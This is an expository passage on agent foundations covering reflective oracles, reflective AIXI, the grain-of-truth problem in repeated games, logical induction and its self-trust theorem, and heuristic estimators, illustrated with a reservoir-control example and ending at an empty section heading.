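An agent that does not know its opponents' code has to learn how they behave. The best-known ideal of a learning agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed by adding actions and rewards to Solomonoff induction. Like Solomonoff induction, it gives every program a starting weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward over time, averaged over the programs by weight.

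If a hypothesis has weight w in this weighted average, or mixture, the mixture gives any sequence of observations at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. If w is 1/1000, for example, no amount of evidence can favor the hypothesis over the mixture by a factor of more than 1,000. When the hypothesis is true, the mixture's total error is therefore limited, and its forecasts approach the correct probabilities.

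The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to have positive weight. AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, but Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not even limit-computable, so it is not one of its own hypotheses. AIXI therefore cannot learn an environment that contains another AIXI. The problem extends beyond AIXI because, as *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* points out, a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

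### Putting the learner on its own list

In their 2015 paper on Solomonoff induction and AIXI, Fallenstein and colleagues replace the programs with oracle machines and give the learner the same reflective oracle as its hypotheses. They start with prediction. A hypothesis is now an oracle machine M that receives the bits so far and outputs the next one. M may loop, so the predictor replaces it with a machine N that does not:

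1. N asks the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2.
2. N flips a fair coin. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer and stops.
3. On tails, it moves to the next question in the binary search, which is about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and flips again.

Suppose the oracle gives M the value 0.3. The answers are then 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, the binary digits of 0.3. N outputs the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with 1/4, the third with 1/8, and so on. It therefore outputs 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 0.3, so it behaves as M does without running M.

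To predict the next bit, the predictor picks one of these machines at random according to the prior weights. It accepts the machine with the probability that the machine would have produced the bits seen so far, and otherwise picks again. Once it accepts a machine, it outputs that machine's next bit. This procedure applies Bayes' rule without calculating posterior weights. Suppose the only hypotheses are a fair coin and a source that always produces 1, with equal weights, and the bits so far are 111. The predictor accepts the coin one time in eight and the constant source every time, so 8/9 of the machines it accepts are the constant source. It outputs 1 with probability 8/9 + 1/18, or 17/18.

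The predictor is an oracle machine that outputs a bit, so it is among its own hypotheses. It can therefore represent an environment that always produces whichever bit the predictor assigns the lower probability. As with the contrary machine, the right probability is 1/2, and the predictor learns to assign it.

A predictor that can refer to its own forecasts can also learn partial patterns. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Kusum cites an earlier proof that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this pattern. The reflective predictor's list includes a hypothesis that predicts a repeat at every even position and copies the predictor's own forecast at every odd one, because an oracle machine can look up those forecasts. The hypothesis and the predictor do equally well on the odd bits, so the hypothesis can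 gain an advantage only on the even bits. The mixture guarantee limits its total advantage, so the probability the predictor gives to the correct even bit must approach 1.

Reflective AIXI applies the same change to an agent that acts. Each hypothesis is an oracle machine that takes the history and the latest action and returns an observation and a reward. Later rewards count for less, so the agent can estimate an action's value to any precision by looking finitely many steps ahead. But no estimate can show that two actions are exactly equal in value, so an agent that refined its estimates until one action came out ahead might never act. Reflective AIXI instead compares the actions with a single question to the oracle, as in the previous section, and the oracle answers even when they tie. This makes Reflective AIXI an oracle machine too, so its hypotheses can include other agents like it.

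### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists had met this difficulty by 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game repeatedly. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees what everyone does, and chooses the best response to its beliefs about the others' strategies. Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning it gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use.

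The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies for which this condition holds when all the players are rational. If each player has a prior over the class, the best response to that prior must also belong to the class, because otherwise the other players' priors leave it out. The condition holds trivially for a single Nash equilibrium if each player starts out certain of the others' strategies, but then nobody learns anything. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive weight.

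The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a small example. Let gₜ be the "grim trigger" strategy that cooperates until round t arrives or either player defects, and then defects forever. The class contains gₜ for every t and the grim trigger that never defects first. Once anyone has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best response is to do the same. Until then, a player only has to decide when to defect first. A player who strongly expects the opponent to defect in round 10 may do best to play g₉, which defects in round 9. As Wyeth and colleagues explain, the best response is in the class whatever the prior. Two players who best respond in this way either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever.

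The example fails if the class also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. After a round in which both players defected, a player who thinks the opponent is probably playing tit for tat may do best to cooperate once to restart cooperation. No grim trigger does this, and tit for tat would copy the defection. This best response is therefore outside the class, and adding it would create new best responses in turn.

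### A class that contains its own best responses

With a reflective oracle, the strategy class can be large enough to close this gap. For a fixed reflective oracle O, the class consists of all oracle machines that read a history of play and output an action, with O completing the action distribution of any machine that may loop, as in the previous section.

Completion makes it possible to list the class. No program can list exactly those machines that always produce an action, but a program can easily list *all* oracle machines, and after completion each one is a strategy. The class contains every computable strategy, whichever reflective oracle one starts from.

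Players also need a prior over the class, and an oracle machine must be able to use it. The simplest approach is the predictor's method of picking a machine and accepting or rejecting it. However, according to a comment on *single bit reflective oracles are enough*, this works only if a program can estimate the prior weights to any chosen accuracy. The usual weights in Solomonoff induction, which halve with each extra bit in the shortest description of a hypothesis, do not allow this, because a program can approximate them only from below and they add up to less than 1.

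For these weights, Wyeth and colleagues construct a single strategy that stands in for the whole prior. Write π(h) for the probability that strategy π gives to a player's own actions in the history h, given what the others did. Let

S(h) = sum of w(π)·π(h) over all strategies π in the class,

where w(π) is the weight of π. The natural probability for the next action a is S(ha)/S(h), where ha is the history h followed by a. But a machine can approximate both of these numbers only from below. If its current value for S(h) is too low, the quotient may be too high, so the machine never has a safe lower bound to work with.

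The solution is a machine Q that uses its own code, which Kleene's theorem allows it to obtain. Let q(h) be the probability that the *completed* version of Q gives to the actions in h. The oracle lets Q estimate this number to any accuracy, and Q outputs action a after h with probability

S(ha)/q(h).

Q can approximate this quotient from below. It turns the lower bounds into an action by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and assigning more of that interval to the actions as the bounds improve. It outputs the action whose share contains the number. If no share ever contains it, Q runs forever, and the oracle supplies the missing probability. Q queries the oracle about itself but never runs itself, so there is no regress.

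Completion can only raise the probability of an action, so

q(ha) ≥ q(h)·S(ha)/q(h) = S(ha) ≥ w(π)·π(ha)

for every strategy π in the class. The completed Q therefore has the mixture guarantee for the entire class, and because it is a completed oracle machine, it belongs to the class too.

Suppose each player expects every opponent to behave like the completed Q. An oracle machine can compute the best response to this belief with the same one-question comparison that reflective AIXI uses. That machine is in the class, so the other players' beliefs already give it positive weight, and every player has a grain of truth. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also uses reflective oracles to solve the problem, along with a variant called a reflective universal inductor.

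### What the players converge to

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem now applies. In any computable repeated game, for every ε > 0, the players' behavior will with probability 1 closely resemble, from some round on, an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than ε by changing strategy. In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care about little beyond the current round eventually choose heads and tails about equally often. As in the one-shot game, the randomness comes from the oracle.

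The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection is an equilibrium, so convergence does not imply that they do well.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, had already claimed in 2016 that this convergence followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's result, provided that every player knew the game and knew that the others were Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, find that the 2016 paper did not state the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem entirely correctly and did not prove it. It did not explicitly construct the class of strategies. It also added an unnecessary condition, because the theorem requires the players to be Bayesian but does not require them to know that the others are.

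The main 2016 result, about unknown games, still holds after the corrections. Its proof appeared in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, Wyeth describes the 2025 paper as effectively the journal version of the earlier paper, though no journal had yet published it.

### Why the impossibility proofs do not apply

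Several theorems had suggested that no rich class could work. John Nachbar's, from 1997 and 2005, concern repeated games like Matching Pennies, in which a player loses by being predictable. He proved that no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The class stays the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping the names of the actions.
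- For every strategy that randomizes, the class contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the random one gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

The conflict arises, for example, when the player who wants to match uses a deterministic strategy. Swapping heads and tails in that strategy gives the opponent one that mismatches in every round. The opponent's strategy is in the class, so the first player has to learn to predict it. But if the first player predicted it and responded well, they would start winning, which contradicts the fact that they lose every round by construction.

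The reflective class fails the condition about deterministic strategies. Suppose an opposing strategy queries the oracle in each round t about whether the t-th machine on the list is more likely to play heads than tails, and then plays the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is the t-th machine for some t, and in that round the opposing strategy always plays the opposite action. So the class contains no deterministic substitute for the opposing strategy.

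Dean Foster and Peyton Young's 2001 result concerns games whose payoffs nobody can know exactly. Suppose a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, changes each payoff in Matching Pennies. A rational player randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly equal expected value, which has probability 0 when the payoffs are random. So the players do not randomize. Either they fail to predict each other, or they predict each other and irrationally pass up the chance to win.

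Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting does not allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs. This reply alone would be weak, because almost every real number is uncomputable and the theorem would then not cover most games. Their stronger reply is that the players' beliefs include machines that sometimes loop, and the way the oracle completes those machines affects the expected values of heads and tails. That leaves enough freedom to make the two values exactly equal in any game the class covers. A player with uncomputable payoffs could round them to nearby fractions, but would then be only approximately rational.

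### When the players do not know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the players also have to learn the rules. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that an unlucky or hostile choice of prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically. For example, a "dogmatic" prior gives high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from a particular policy leads to zero reward forever.

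*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* applies this to Matching Pennies. One player, who wants to match, repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. The first wins 2/3 of the rounds and the second wins 1/3. Each could win every round by changing strategy, but each has a dogmatic prior that makes any change look disastrous. Neither player tries anything else as long as its current policy earns something, so neither sees evidence against its belief. Although both priors give positive weight to the truth, the players never reach an equilibrium.

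Thompson sampling avoids this by making the players explore. Each player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts for a period as if that hypothesis were certain. It then updates its weights and picks again. Each period lasts until the remaining rewards count for only a small fraction of what they did at its start, and this fraction shrinks over time. A player with a dogmatic prior will occasionally pick a hypothesis under which changing policy is safe, try the change, and observe the result.

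Suppose every player in a computable game uses Thompson sampling over all the environments that oracle machines can produce. Then, for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player is within ε of its best response approaches 1. The players need not know at the start that other players exist. Wyeth and colleagues require, as the 2016 paper did not, that the prior weights sum to exactly 1 and that the agent can estimate them. Otherwise, sampling can fail to return a hypothesis. This requirement excludes the usual Solomonoff weights.

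The players learn only about situations that arise, so they may respond badly to a move that nobody has made before. The guarantee also compares an agent only with the best it could do from its present position. If a controller experiments by opening the sluice all the way and destroys the dam, no later action can improve matters, so the controller then counts as optimal. A cautious Bayesian agent would have avoided the experiment, but the same caution can leave it stuck with a false belief.

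### A search that settles without announcing it

The proof that reflective oracles exist gives no way of finding one. The 2016 paper added an algorithm that produces one in the limit. The algorithm lists all possible questions to the oracle and builds a table of answers in stages. At stage k, a candidate table gives, for each of the first k questions, the probability that the oracle answers 1, rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.

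The algorithm tests a candidate by running the machines in those k questions for at most k steps each. If one of the first k questions comes up during a run, the table supplies the answer, with a small allowance for rounding. If a later question comes up or the run reaches its time limit, the machine stops without an output. If a machine M still outputs 1 with probability above p under these limits, the table must answer 1 to (M, p) with certainty. If M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, the table must answer 0. A computer can check all of this in finite time.

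If a candidate passes, the algorithm extends it with one more question and finer probabilities. If no extension passes, it backtracks and tries another candidate. The search always has a candidate left to try, because a reflective oracle exists and rounding its answers gives candidates that pass at every stage. Each stage has finitely many candidates, so the algorithm can revise it only finitely often. Every answer eventually settles, and the settled answers converge to a reflective oracle.

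However, nobody can tell when an answer has settled. For example, suppose a machine checks the even numbers one by one and outputs 1 if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and the search starts with a table whose entry is 0 for whether this machine outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. If the conjecture is true, that answer can stand forever. If the first counterexample is enormous, the table passes every test for a huge number of stages before it fails, and the algorithm then has to discard everything it built on that answer.

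*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) nevertheless counts this as an advantage over AIXI. Reflective AIXI has an "anytime" algorithm, which one can stop at any moment for a provisional answer, whereas AIXI itself is limit-computable only in a version that takes nearly optimal actions. The same paper considers it a serious limitation that reflective AIXI still models an agent with unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. The search is also too slow to be practical, since just ten questions with 1,025 possible values each give more than 10³⁰ possible tables.

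### One oracle for everyone

All of these results assume that the players share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. It matters when the opponents are as powerful as the player, which is the case the oracle was meant to handle. The class for any reflective oracle contains all computable strategies, so the assumption makes no difference against ordinary programs.

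The dam controllers from the previous section can fail to coordinate if they have different reflective oracles. Suppose the upstream controller's oracle selects the equilibrium in which only the upstream dam releases water, and the downstream controller's oracle selects the one in which only the downstream dam does. Each controller uses its own oracle to model the other and concludes that the other will hold back, so both release water even though neither has made an error in reasoning.

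Repeated play might correct such a mistake, but the convergence theorem no longer guarantees it. Every probability distribution over sequences, however uncomputable, becomes computable with some reflective oracle. Two oracles can therefore produce very different classes, and a strategy that relies on one oracle may be missing from the list of a player who uses the other. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether the classes for all reflective oracles have anything in common beyond what ordinary programs can compute.

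A shared oracle also gives agents ready-made conventions. Suppose both controllers ask whether a machine that only loops outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. Unless the oracle assigns the machine a value of exactly 1/2, they both get the same answer, and they could use it to decide which dam releases. They could not work out that answer by reasoning about the machine, and there are infinitely many such machines. However, the controllers do not share the oracle's random draws, so they cannot use it as a shared coin flip.

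The learning results thus assume less than the one-shot games, in which every player started with the others' code. Here the players start with only a shared list of possible strategies and shared answers to questions that the machines' own behavior leaves open. That is still far more than two strangers would have. Strangers could get both by agreeing to run the same search algorithm in the same order, but a faster player might already have abandoned answers that a slower one was still using.

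Wyeth and colleagues speculate that a shared oracle might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind, and they consider it sensible for an agent predicting itself. Tonight's version of the reservoir program and the dawn version can run the same search, but the dawn version will have run it for six hours longer, and tonight's version has no estimate of how many of its current answers will have changed by then. Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that reflective oracles do not exist in the real world, and that real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict one another.

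## Logical induction and trust in one's later estimates (2016–2022)

The dawn version of the reservoir program will know more than tonight's version, partly because it will have thought for longer. Neither the self-describing distribution nor a reflective oracle models that difference, because each gives finished answers that no program can compute. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe a computable reasoner whose probabilities change from day to day as it thinks, and prove that it learns to trust its later probabilities. Philosophers had already debated for decades whether a rational person should have that kind of trust.

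### Deferring to one's future credences

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that people should defer to their future credences. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, states this Reflection principle roughly as follows: a person's credence in any proposition should equal the credence she expects to have in it later. Suppose an agent thinks tonight that there is a 30% chance the gauge will read high at dawn. It would put the probability of a flood at 80% after a high reading and at 10% otherwise. Its expected later probability of a flood is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, so its probability tonight should be 31%.

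Despite its name, this rule differs from the probabilistic reflection principle, which concerns the probabilities a distribution assigns to statements about its own *present* probabilities. Someone who knows exactly what she believes now may still distrust her later beliefs, for example because she expects to be brainwashed tomorrow.

Cases of that kind are the usual objection. Van Fraassen (1995) reports that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses and the Sirens, in which Ulysses should not adopt in advance the beliefs he expects to have while the Sirens sing. *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle* (2013) reports a general consensus that future beliefs do not have this authority for non-ideal reasoners. The paper agrees, but argues that the principle was never about reasons for belief.

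One can also apply the rule to someone else's credences, a familiar generalization that Spohn (2023) calls the expert principle. An agent that hands a decision to a separate successor would need this generalization, since the credences it defers to are not its own.

The best-known argument for Reflection involves betting. If a person's credences violate Reflection, a bookmaker can offer her a series of bets over time that together lose her money, even though each is fair by her credences when she accepts it. Briggs points out that people use the same type of argument, called a diachronic Dutch book, to defend Bayes' rule, so a counterexample to Reflection threatens that defense too. Garrabrant and colleagues also start from betting, but they limit the bookmaker's computing power.

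### A market in sentences

A coherent probability distribution assigns probability 1 to every theorem, so it cannot describe a reasoner that is still working out which statements are theorems. A bookmaker who knows the 87,653rd digit of π could win money from anyone who is uncertain of it.

Garrabrant and colleagues model the reasoner as a market that sets a price for every sentence each day. A share of a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n. A *deductive process*, such as a program that lists theorems of Peano arithmetic, outputs more proved sentences every day.

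A *trader* is a program that produces a trading strategy each day, and the strategy says how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. The trader has to meet two conditions:

- It must be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to write down its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- Its orders must depend continuously on the prices, so that a tiny change in a price causes only a small change in the order.

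A trader's holdings on day n have one value for each assignment of true and false that fits the sentences proved so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. For example, if the price of 1 + 1 = 2 stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share a day. Once the deductive process has proved the sentence, every share brings a profit of 50 cents.

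A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. When the deductive process proves "φ or ψ", the holdings become worth at least $10, even if neither φ nor ψ is provable alone.

A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. The prices converge to a coherent distribution over the complete theories that extend the axioms, though they need not be coherent on any particular day.

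The prices of provable sentences can also approach 1 before their proofs are found. Call a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … *easy to write* if some program produces φₙ in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. If every sentence in such a sequence is provable, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long the proofs are. Otherwise a trader could profit by repeatedly buying the underpriced sentences and waiting for the proofs. So if a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, then for large enough n the inductor assigns probability near 1 by day n to the claim that the n-th output is one of these, perhaps long before anyone could compute that output.

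### Finding prices that nobody can beat

The construction has to set prices that depend on the traders' orders, which in turn depend on the prices. With a single trader, it uses a rule that adjusts any set of prices by adding to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and then cutting the result off at 0 and 1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot gain.

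This works for self-referential sentences because a trader's orders must vary continuously with prices. Let χ mean "my price today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy one share of χ at any price below 50 cents and sell one at any other price, no price would be stable. But if its order changes smoothly from buying one share at 49 cents to selling one at 51 cents, it trades nothing at 50 cents, and the price can stay there. The existence proof for the self-describing distribution had to fill in a similar jump, but here the rules forbid such jumps.

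A program can't always find the exact fixed point, so it searches through fractional prices until it finds prices that limit the trader's gain on day n to at most 1/2ⁿ dollars. The trader's total gain over all days is then less than $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues combine all efficient traders into a single "trading firm". For the k-th trader and every whole-number budget b, the firm includes a copy of the trader with its orders scaled back so that it can never lose more than b dollars. Each copy has weight 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. If any trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too. The firm would then also exploit the market, since the weighted losses of the other copies add up to at most $2. But the prices keep the firm's gains below $1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

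### Knowing one's present prices

A price is the output of a program, so the theory can express sentences about it. The *introspection theorem* covers any easy-to-write sequence φₙ, with bounds aₙ and bₙ that may themselves depend continuously on the prices. For any easily computed margins δₙ that shrink to 0, there are errors εₙ that also shrink to 0, such that:

- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ gives the sentence "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" a probability above 1 − εₙ;
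- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside the range from aₙ − δₙ to bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ gives that sentence a probability below εₙ.

This is weaker than the probabilistic reflection principle, which the self-describing distribution satisfies exactly and for every sentence. The inductor needs a margin, makes errors, and has to learn each pattern, but a program can compute it.

For sentences that undermine themselves, fix a fraction p between 0 and 1 and let χₙ be a sentence for which the theory proves

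χₙ ↔ Pₙ(χₙ) < p.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(χₙ) converges to p. If p is 0.8, the price of χₙ on a late day n is so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side of that value it is on. The proportion of the sentences χₙ that are true comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again.

### Trusting a later price

The theorems about the future use expected values. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1 that the theory defines, such as the output of a long calculation. On day n the inductor's expectation of X is

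Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × (sum of Pₙ("X > i/n") for i from 0 to n − 1).

A *deferral function* f tells the inductor which later day to defer to. It must satisfy two conditions: f(n) is later than n, and a program can compute f(n) in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of f(n). Both n + 1 and 2ⁿ qualify. The second condition ensures that a trader with a bet from day n can recognize the later day when it comes. Write m for f(n), and let "≈" mean that the difference between two sides shrinks to 0 as n grows. For every easy-to-write sequence of quantities Xₙ or sentences φₙ,

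- Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ)") (*expected future expectations*);
- Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Pₘ(φₙ)") (*no expected net update*).

The second formula is van Fraassen's principle with an error that vanishes over time. It is plausible because a trader could profit if it failed. Suppose the price of φₙ is repeatedly 5 cents below what the inductor expects it to be on day m. Each time, the trader buys a share of φₙ and sells a bundle of shares that will together pay out the day-m price. On day m, the trader sells the share of φₙ at that price, which covers the payout, and keeps about 5 cents.

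However, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that a reasoner can satisfy this formula and still distrust itself. For example, a reasoner might give φ a probability of 50% and expect to become certain of either φ or its negation, with equal chances, but also think that its answer will be wrong. Its expected later probability equals its present one, 50%, yet if it learned that it was going to believe φ, it would conclude that φ was false.

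The *self-trust theorem* rules this out. It needs a way to pick out the cases in which the later price exceeds some threshold p. Take a small positive width δ and give a later price x the weight

- 0 if x is at most p;
- (x − p)/δ if x is between p and p + δ;
- 1 if x is above p + δ.

Call this weight w(x), and let 1(φₙ) be the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The threshold and width may vary with n, as long as they are easy to compute (the threshold may also depend continuously on the prices). The theorem is that

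Eₙ("1(φₙ) × w(Pₘ(φₙ))") ≥ p × Eₙ("w(Pₘ(φₙ))"),

apart from a shortfall that shrinks to 0. If the weight on the right has a positive expectation, one can divide by it. Roughly, the probability of φₙ today, *given* that its later price will be above p, is at least p.

The theorem follows from a more general version of expected future expectations. Garrabrant and colleagues show that replacing φₙ with its later price leaves the inductor's expectation approximately unchanged, even when both are multiplied by a weight that depends continuously on prices up to day m. The left side is therefore approximately Eₙ("Pₘ(φₙ) × w(Pₘ(φₙ))"). The weight is positive only when the later price is above p, so this expectation is at least p times the expected weight.

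For example, let φₙ mean "opening the sluice is safe on night n", where this is a question of long calculation, and suppose n is late enough for the errors to be negligible. Tonight's version thinks the dawn price will be 0.97 with probability 20%, 0.955 with probability 10% and 0.40 with probability 70%. The price tonight must then be about

0.2 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.955 + 0.7 × 0.40 ≈ 0.57.

With a threshold of 0.95 and a width of 0.01, the three dawn prices have weights 1, 0.5 and 0. The expected weight is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. The weighted expectation of φₙ is 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.955 ≈ 0.242, which is more than 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.2375. Dividing 0.242 by 0.25 gives about 0.97. Tonight's version gives only slightly better than even odds that opening the sluice is safe, but it would be over 95% confident if it learned that the dawn version would be.

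### Why the threshold has to be gradual

The theorem would be false with a sharp threshold, which would give weight 1 to every later price of at least p and weight 0 to the rest. For example, let φₙ be the sentence "the price of φₙ on day m will be below 0.5". That price will be extremely close to 0.5, and on day n the inductor can't predict which side it will fall on, so it gives each side a probability of about 50%.

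With a sharp threshold of 0.5, φₙ is false if the later price is at least 0.5. The left side of the inequality is therefore about 0, while the right side is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The inductor is right to violate the inequality here, because anyone who learned that the price would be at least 0.5 could deduce that φₙ was false.

With a gradual threshold of width 0.01, a later price of 0.50001 has weight only 0.001. If the later price is 0.50001 whenever it is above the threshold, the right side falls to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.00025, and the permitted shortfall covers the difference. Lowering the threshold to 0.48 instead gives both possible prices weight 1. The left side is then about 0.5 and the right side is 0.48, so the inequality holds easily.

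The inductor can therefore estimate the truth of a paradoxical sentence better than its later self if it learns exactly which side of the threshold the later price will fall on, but not if it learns only that the price will be very near the threshold. Armstrong's analysis of Löb's theorem for probabilities depended on a similar small loss of precision.

### Confidence in the axioms

A logical inductor that observes Peano arithmetic also comes to trust that theory, in a limited sense. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, the probability it gives on day n to

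"Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with g(n) or fewer symbols"

approaches 1. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because Peano arithmetic proves each of these sentences, if only by checking every string up to that length. The inductor just reaches its conclusion much sooner.

Assuming that theories are consistent until someone finds a contradiction would work as well on these sentences. But the inductor also learns to recognize inconsistent theories early. If a program can efficiently generate a sequence of inconsistent theories, the inductor's probability on day n that the n-th theory is inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are enormously long.

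The probability of the unrestricted sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1, as does the probability of any sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes. If the price of such a sentence fell toward 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1, but its holdings would grow without limit, and no proof would ever rule out that each share was worth $1. The same argument applied to the negation keeps the price away from 1.

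Löb's theorem therefore still affects the inductor, whose limiting probability for □A → A is below 1 whenever Peano arithmetic does not prove A. The inductor never becomes certain of the general principle that the proof-based agent needed at step 3 of its argument. Its trust in its later prices doesn't depend on that principle, because this trust consists of approximately correct expectations that the inductor learns without having to prove anything.

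A related theorem helps with the button problem if there is a deadline. In this version, the n-th agent in an endless line presses the button unless the inductor gives at least 99% probability to the claim that a search through the later agents will find, within g(n) steps, one that presses. If nobody pressed after some point, all the later searches would run forever. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for machines that never halt, the inductor's probability that the n-th machine halts within g(n) steps approaches 0. The probability would therefore drop below 99%, so an agent would press. Without a deadline this argument fails, because the inductor can keep giving a positive probability that a machine which never halts will halt eventually.

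### From estimates to choices

All of these guarantees concern the long run. A logical inductor remains one even if the prices on any finite number of days are replaced with nonsense, so no theorem applies to a particular night at the reservoir. There is also no way to calculate how long to wait. If a program could compute, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1, one could use it to decide whether any sentence is provable. One would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a price that is too low after the computed day, and one of the two searches would always succeed. This is impossible, because no program can decide provability.

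The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to use because it searches by brute force through possible prices and checks them against every relevant assignment of truth values. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Solomonoff induction, as an ideal for studying good reasoning. It also doesn't choose what to think about, so it can't prioritize a question that bears on an urgent decision.

The self-trust theorem avoids the Ulysses objection only because it assumes that the later prices come from the same program, running correctly, with more time and more proved theorems. The theorem doesn't apply if a hardware fault might corrupt the later version. It also doesn't apply to a successor that runs a different inductor, which would require something like the expert principle.

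Even with the same program and sound hardware, an agent can trust its later estimates without approving the choices it will base on them. The theorem supports the inference from "the dawn version will be confident that opening the sluice is safe" to "opening the sluice is probably safe". To decide whether to wait, tonight's version must also predict what the dawn version will do with its estimates, and compare that with acting now. That requires a decision rule and sensible beliefs about actions it is unlikely to take, and a logical inductor alone provides neither. Even with both, it is a separate question whether an expected utility maximizer would leave its successor unchanged.

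### Estimates that rest on arguments

Logical inductors learn from track records, and their prices do not come with reasons. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a reasoner that bases its estimates on explicit arguments, and raise the possibility that it could trust itself where a proof system cannot.

They start from how mathematicians guess at unproved results. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we should expect about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2, and so infinitely many such pairs. The only step that isn't deductive is the *presumption of independence*, which takes the average of XY to be the product of their averages unless one knows of a connection between X and Y.

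A proof checker takes a sentence and a supposed proof, and answers "true", "false" or "not a valid proof". A *heuristic estimator* takes a sentence and any number of arguments, and always returns a best guess. Christiano and colleagues want it to have six properties:

- its estimate of a constant is that constant;
- its estimates of sums add up;
- it respects proofs;
- it ignores irrelevant arguments;
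- it ignores the order and repetition of arguments;
- it presumes independence by default.

They knew of no estimator that had all six.

Such an estimator may be able to avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, because it would only have to expect its errors to average out, not certify that its conclusions are true. The self-trust theorem shows that a computable reasoner can come close to this.

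But two features of heuristic arguments make this kind of trust harder to state than it is for an inductor. First, the probabilities don't account for the chance that a new argument will overturn an old one. The reasoning about primes that differ by 2 also applies to primes that differ by 1, and gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. An estimator that fully trusted its probability of 1 would have assigned probability 0 to this correction.

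Second, Christiano and colleagues expect that valid arguments will sometimes make even the best estimator's estimates worse. Suppose a quantity is the sum of two terms, 100 and −100, and the estimator's initial estimate for each is 0. Its estimate of the sum is then correct. An argument that reveals only the first term moves that estimate to 100, and a second argument, revealing the other term, moves it back to 0. An estimator that trusts its later estimates therefore can't assume that each new argument will bring them closer to the truth.

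## Agents that predict their own actions (2023–2026)

An agent that trusts its later estimates still has to predict how it will act on them. AIXI and its reflective version don't make this prediction. They plan the best action for every possible situation and assume they will follow the plan. In Ulysses' place, such an agent would plan to listen to the Sirens and then sail past them, without having itself tied to the mast. Since 2023, researchers have studied agents that learn to predict their own actions from experience, as they learn to predict everything else.

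### One step better than the prediction

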